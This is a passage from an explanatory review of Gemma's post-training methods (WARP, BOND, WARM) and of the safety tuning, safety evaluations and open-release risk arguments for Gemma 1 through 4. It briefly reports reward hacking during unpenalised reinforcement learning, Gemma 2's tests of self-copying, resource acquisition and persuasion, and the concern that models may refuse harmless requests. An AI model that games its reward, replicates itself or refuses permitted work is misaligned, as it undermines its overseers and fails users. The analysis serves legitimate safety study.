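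The first average is the anchor. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is relative to a running average of the policy's own past parameters, as in J-BOND:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} + \mu\,\theta.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, the anchor mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. It starts at the SFT model and gradually follows the policy, so the policy can move further from the SFT model later in training.

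The next average combines separate runs. Two or more policies start from the same parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ and train on the same prompts in different orders. Write $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes that two of these runs make to the parameters, and $\Omega$ for the angle between them. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) merges the runs into

$$\theta_{\mathrm{slerp}} = \theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2,$$

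usually with $\lambda = 0.5$. WARP applies the formula separately to each layer.

Two perpendicular changes of length 1, such as $\delta_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\delta_2 = (0, 1)$, have a plain average of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its length is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, so the merged model lies closer to the starting point than either policy does. SLERP multiplies each change by $\sin 45^\circ / \sin 90^\circ \approx 0.71$ instead of 0.5, giving $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has length 1. Plain averaging shrinks the change more as runs are added, and the average of five perpendicular changes of length 1 has length 0.45. The changes in the Gemma experiments were close to perpendicular, so this shrinkage matters in practice.

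The last step moves the merged model part of the way back to the start:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{slerp}}.$$

With the team's usual $\eta = 0.3$, the merged change in the example shrinks from length 1 to 0.3. Preserving the length first and shrinking it in a separate step lets developers choose how far back to go. In the example, plain averaging is the same as SLERP followed by $\eta = 0.71$. Moving back reduces KL proportionally more than it reduces reward. The resulting model becomes the starting point for the next round.

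### The Gemma 7B experiments

The team tested WARP on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, conversational prompts and a large reward model. When the anchor was the SFT model, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and at −0.46 with a strength of 0.01. (The scale is arbitrary, and higher is better.) Without a penalty, the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely because of reward hacking. With the moving anchor, the reward was higher at a given KL and didn't level off as early.

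Merging two policies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either policy alone or their plain average, at a slightly higher KL. Moving the merged model back towards the starting weights produced better combinations of reward and KL than any point along the original training runs. Merging more policies, up to five, improved the results further.

All these results use the reward model's own scores, which become unreliable when the trained model is far from the SFT model. The team therefore also compared its models' answers side by side with those of three Mistral AI models. An answer scored 1.5 if it was much better than its rival, 1 if better and 0.5 if slightly better, with matching negative scores if it was worse. The table shows average scores.

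| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v0.2 | Against Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| REINFORCE with moving anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Simple REINFORCE with a moving anchor did about as well as Gemma 1.1, which Google trained with J-BOND. This suggests that the moving anchor may account for much of J-BOND's advantage over older methods, although the two models may have been trained with different reward models and data. Merging then raised the scores modestly, and they stopped improving after round 3.

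The round 3 model beat Gemma 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks in the table, including grade-school maths (GSM8K, 66.8% to 55.6%) and Python programming (HumanEval, 50.0% to 46.9%). The table has no row for REINFORCE alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from merging.

WARP's main drawback is the amount of computation that training requires. Three rounds, with two policies in each, took 46,000 training steps in total, about five times as many as a single run of 9,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers use more computation to improve post-training. The runs within a round can happen in parallel, and the final model needs no more computation to use than any other model of its size. Still, neither results table includes a single long run with the same total computation, which would be the fairest baseline.

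### What Gemma 2 used

Gemma 2 came out in the same month as WARP. *Gemma 2* reports that the team averaged models from pipeline runs with different hyperparameters, citing "Ramé et al., 2024". Ramé was first author of both WARM and WARP that year, but the reference list in the paper's June 2024 version shows the citation is to WARP.

This doesn't establish that Gemma 2 used all of WARP. The team didn't mention SLERP, a moving anchor or interpolation towards the start, and their "average" may well have been a plain one. They probably did use a moving anchor if the RLHF algorithm was close to J-BOND. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that they "average the models obtained after each phase". This could mean averaging the SFT model with the RLHF model, which would resemble WARP's step back towards the start, or merging several models at the end of each phase.

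A larger teacher model now wrote most of the example answers for SFT. The team also used distillation on the student's own answers, with the teacher's token probabilities guiding the student. Some of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, without the original answers. The reward model was about ten times the policy's size, so the one for the 27B version would have had a few hundred billion parameters. The team didn't report using WARM, though it would have been a natural choice because running several reward models of that size as an ensemble would take a great deal of compute.

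Human raters held conversations with the models in 500 scenarios, averaging 8.4 user turns, and scored them from 1 to 5:

| Model | User satisfaction | Achieving the conversation's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.20 | 4.24 |

Even the 2B model beat Gemma 1.1 7B. In a separate test, Gemma 1.1 7B followed every instruction in 24.3% of prompts, compared with 34.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 37.7% for the 27B model.

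It isn't possible to say how much of this came from averaging, because none of the report's ablations (experiments that change one part of a system at a time) tests a post-training step. They cover distillation during pre-training, the model's architecture and sensitivity to prompt formatting. Better pre-training must explain some of the gain, since the 9B model before post-training scored 71.3% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 64.4% for the first Gemma 7B.

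### Gemma 3 names all three methods

The clearest link between Ferret's research and a released model is in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, from March 2025. The team wrote that they based the reinforcement learning phase on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. The policy learned from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, so the team used WARM's central idea. They didn't explain what the improvements were, how many models they averaged, or which of WARP's steps they kept.

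Gemma 3 also added rewards that don't depend on a learned model of human preferences. The reward came from running the code for programming tasks, and from comparing the answer with a known solution for maths problems. A policy can't raise its score on a maths problem by padding a wrong answer, though it can still be rewarded for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. The team didn't say how they combined these rewards with the human-preference reward. That detail would be especially useful for BOND, which relies on ranking answers, because a right-or-wrong reward leaves many answers tied.

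The largest improvements over Gemma 2 were in maths:

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath (unpublished problems) | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 |

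This pattern fits the new maths rewards, and the small change in factual recall is unsurprising because post-training adds little knowledge. But the team also improved distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher and changed the pre-training data, and the report has no experiment that removes BOND, WARM or WARP.

People also preferred Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 2 27B on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2 27B, a gap that corresponds to winning about 66% of direct comparisons.

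### Gemma 4 discloses less

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It doesn't name or cite BOND, WARM or WARP. Gemma 4 probably still used some form of them, especially as Ramé, Sessa and Ferret are all core contributors, but this is an inference from the two reports. The report also doesn't describe how the team trained the thinking mode, and that training could have required substantial changes to the reinforcement learning.

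Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond and 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4% and 20.8% respectively. The smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matched Gemma 3 27B overall. However, the Gemma 4 models used a thinking mode in these tests that Gemma 3 lacks, so the gains reflect extra computation at answer time as well as better training.

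## What the reports say about safety tuning of open-weight models (2024 to 2026)

The Gemma Team also used post-training to make the models safer, which is harder with open weights. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and answers, and it can correct or withdraw the model. In *Gemma*, the team acknowledged that it would lack these filters and couldn't reverse the release. It also couldn't prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the models for harmful purposes, although the terms of use prohibited such uses.

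Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads by August. Many were probably repeat downloads, but Google can't recall any of the copies.

The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends more on its training, which gives only partial protection. The team released a raw version of each model, partly to encourage safety research, and this version goes through neither SFT nor RLHF. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the assistant's safety training.

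### Safety measures during training

For the first Gemma models, the team started by filtering the pre-training data, using simple rules and trained classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text and certain personal information. This filtering is the only training safeguard that also covers the pretrained models, and a model can't easily reproduce information it wasn't trained on. The team didn't disclose how much text the filters removed or how much harmful text they missed.

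In post-training, the team filtered the synthetic examples. It also chose the final data mixture and training settings to make the models more helpful while limiting harmful answers and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The reports on all four generations mention examples of hedging and refusals, whose stated purpose is to reduce hallucinations rather than prevent misuse. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, such as a date, doesn't necessarily make it refuse to help with a crime.

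In *Gemma 2*, the team listed six kinds of content that its safety policies are meant to prevent:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content, including the promotion of self-harm
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

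A model should refuse outright to produce the first kind of content, but it should usually give an accurate answer to a question about medicine.

The team devotes one sentence to how post-training enforces the list, saying that it used both SFT and RLHF to steer the models "away from undesirable behavior". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* repeats the sentence and adds that the reinforcement learning rewards were meant to improve various abilities "while minimizing model harmfulness".

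The reports leave out most of what another developer would need to reproduce the safety training. The team didn't disclose what share of the SFT examples or preference comparisons concerned safety, or what raters should prefer when the more helpful answer was also the riskier one. Harmlessness may have had its own reward model, or raters may have considered it in their general comparisons. If there were separate rewards, their relative weights would matter a lot, because too little weight on harmlessness makes a model help with harmful requests and too much makes it refuse innocent ones. None of the reports compares a model's safety before and after RLHF, so the effect of RLHF alone on safety is unknown.

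It is also unclear what Ferret's methods contributed to safety. BOND penalises the worst answers most, which would suit safety training if the reward model ranks harmful answers last. WARM's averaged reward models memorise fewer labelling errors, which could help with borderline requests that raters judge inconsistently. Both benefits are plausible, but the Gemma reports don't include tests of either.

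### Human comparisons

The most informative safety results come from human raters who compared Gemma's answers with another model's. For the first Gemma models, raters compared answers with those of Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on about 400 held-out prompts that tested "basic safety protocols". For Gemma 2, the other model was the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the team didn't state how many prompts it used.

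| Model | Opponent | Win / tie / loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 42.9% / 30.2% / 26.9% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 44.8% / 22.9% / 32.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GPT-4o | 37.4% / 10.8% / 51.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | 48.2% / 19.2% / 28.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o | 49.6% / 10.8% / 39.6% | 55% |

(The percentages for Gemma 2 9B add up to only 95.7%. The loss figure is probably a misprint, since the win rate fits the other two.)

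Gemma 2B beat Mistral on safety but clearly lost to it on following instructions. This makes sense because refusing a harmful request takes much less ability than writing good code. The team reported 95% intervals of about ±2 points for both Gemma models, which is narrower than 400 single judgements would allow, so raters probably judged each prompt more than once. Both models would stay above 50% even with intervals of ±4 points.

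The 15-point difference between Gemma 1.1 7B and Gemma 2 9B is large, and both were compared against the same opponent. But the difference can't be attributed to RLHF, because the team changed the pre-training, the SFT data and the reward model between the two. The gap between the 9B and 27B models means little without confidence intervals.

A win rate also doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers, because a model can win a comparison in which both answers are harmful if its own is slightly less harmful. Raters judging safety may also prefer a flat refusal to a useful answer, even when the request only sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The team didn't publish a rate of unjustified refusals for either generation.

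### Public benchmarks and personal data

Gemma 2's results on public safety benchmarks were mixed:

| Test | Better score | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity (toxic text) | lower | 8.04 | 8.25 | 8.84 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text) | lower | 38.75 | 39.30 | 38.42 |
| Winogender (gender bias) | higher | 57.64 | 79.17 | 77.22 |
| WinoBias 1_2 (gender bias) | higher | 59.22 | 78.09 | 81.94 |
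| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | higher | 86.06 | 88.58 | 85.99 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | higher | 45.34 | 50.27 | 51.60 |

The largest gains, roughly 20 points, were on Winogender and WinoBias 1_2, which test whether a model works out who a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes about jobs. Some of these gains may reflect general ability, since a model can also score higher by understanding sentences better. Both Gemma 2 models did slightly worse than Gemma 1.1 7B on RealToxicity, which measures how toxic a model's text is and is closer to what safety training is for. The benchmarks don't necessarily conflict with the human comparisons, since a model can get better at refusing harmful requests without writing less toxic text in general.

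The team also tested whether the models reproduce personal information from their training data. It gave each model 50 tokens of training text and checked whether the next 50 matched the original. A Google detection tool flagged some possible personal information in text the first Gemma models had memorised, though none in its most sensitive class. It flagged none for Gemma 3. The tool tends to err by flagging too much, so the Gemma 3 result is fairly reassuring, at least for this way of prompting.

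### From dangerous-capability tests to a "streamlined" set

The Gemma 2 team also tested the 27B model for abilities relevant to extreme risks. The model solved 34 of 76 challenges in an easier hacking suite but only 1 of 13 in Google DeepMind's own suite. It passed none of ten tests related to copying itself and acquiring resources, and it had little knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It was good at building rapport, and it persuaded 34% of study participants to click a suspicious link, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro (36%).

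For Gemma 3, the team replaced this programme with a "streamlined" set of evaluations. It reasoned that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about less capable ones, so it could reserve detailed tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. The only dangerous-capability test in the Gemma 3 report covers CBRN knowledge, which the team tested because the models had improved in science and maths. The team again found little such knowledge.

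The Gemma 2 results mostly support this reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the stronger model, solved 62 of the 76 easier hacking challenges and completed more steps in the self-copying tests (25 of 45, against 22 for Gemma 2 27B). But the reasoning only works if the stronger model tests as safe, and the Gemma 3 team didn't name that model or give its results. The reasoning also covers only what a model can do, because how readily it helps with harmful requests depends on its own safety training.

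The team tested Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 with a large number of synthetic prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and human raters labelled whether each answer violated the safety policies. The team described Gemma 2's violation rate as "significantly lower", especially on child safety, and Gemma 3's as "significantly low overall", but gave no figure for either. Rates of 0.1% and 3% could both count as low, and the difference matters for a model that many people use without filters.

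### Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists five harms instead of six. It separates hate speech from harassment and drops personal information and medical advice. The policies themselves may not have narrowed, because Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, presents the same five only as examples.

The team reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, with "minimal policy violations" at all sizes and few unjustified refusals. It tested the models without safety filters, which is the right choice for open weights, since users get no filters by default. But neither document gives figures for violations or refusals. The claim of minimal violations covers text and image prompts, although three of the five models also accept audio. The team also doesn't state whether thinking mode was on during the tests.

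The missing dangerous-capability results are a bigger gap. The team says that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, and that the release upheld the commitments in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. The team may well have tested for hacking and CBRN knowledge, but it published no results. It ran the CBRN test on Gemma 3 because that model's science and maths scores had improved, and that reason is much stronger for Gemma 4. For example, Gemma 4 31B has a competitive programming rating of 2150, up from 110 for Gemma 3 27B.

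Google also released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use a model for. The first Gemma's terms were stricter and prohibited harmful uses. They couldn't stop a determined bad actor, but they gave Google legal grounds to object.

Developers who want a safe product can add a filter such as ShieldGemma 2, a separate model for classifying harmful images. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports that, on an internal test with about 500 examples per category, the model caught around 90% of the sexual, dangerous and violent images, though about a fifth of the images it flagged as violent were acceptable. People who intend harm can leave such filters out.

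In *Gemma 4* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed Google's public summary of Gemma 4's training content. It gave the summary about 89 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. The scores help readers judge Google's openness about data, but the review didn't test how the model responds to harmful requests.

### Does releasing Gemma add to overall risk?

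The first Gemma team argued that the release would have a "negligible effect" on overall AI risk because people already had access to more capable systems. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 teams repeated the claim, pointing to the number of larger and more powerful open models.

The argument is about marginal risk, meaning the harm with the release minus the harm that would have happened anyway. If someone who wants to write disinformation can already download a better model, releasing Gemma adds little harm. This was fairly convincing for the first Gemma, whose 7B version only tied with Mistral 7B on following instructions.

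The argument is less convincing for the later models, because larger models aren't a full substitute for Gemma, whose main appeal is how much it can do on modest hardware. The Gemma 2 team reported that the 27B model slightly surpassed Llama 3 70B and the 340B-parameter Nemotron-4 on Chatbot Arena, which made it the top open-weight model there. In the Gemma 3 team's Arena table, the only open model ranked above Gemma 3 27B was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A compressed Gemma 3 27B takes up about 14 GB, so it can run on a good home computer, where no provider sees the requests. Someone who wants that privacy can't easily switch to DeepSeek-R1.

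One objection is that anybody with money can rent enough hardware for the larger models. Another is that Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not how much harm a model can do, and Gemma 2 27B did poorly on the harder hacking tests. These objections are strong for the most serious threats, such as a well-funded group of hackers, but weaker for scams and harassment, where many people with little skill or money might use whatever is free and convenient.

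Another problem is that every developer can make the same argument by pointing to everyone else's models. Each irreversible release then gives the next developer another model to point to, so the total risk can grow even if no single release adds much. The developer of the strongest open model can't honestly use the argument, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

"Negligible" was also a judgement based on little evidence. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 teams wrote that they had received no reports of malicious use, but people who misuse a model on their own computers are unlikely to report it, and Google can't see what they do. The first team admitted that the harms of open models were "not yet well defined" and that no established framework existed for evaluating them.

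The Gemma 4 report drops the claim, even though more open models were stronger than Gemma by then. The team's own Arena table from June 2026 has seven open-weight entries above Gemma 4 31B, though the highest-rated would win only about 53% of direct comparisons with it. All seven have at least 744 billion parameters, while a compressed Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 GB of memory, so the objection about hardware still applies. The team didn't explain why it left the claim out.
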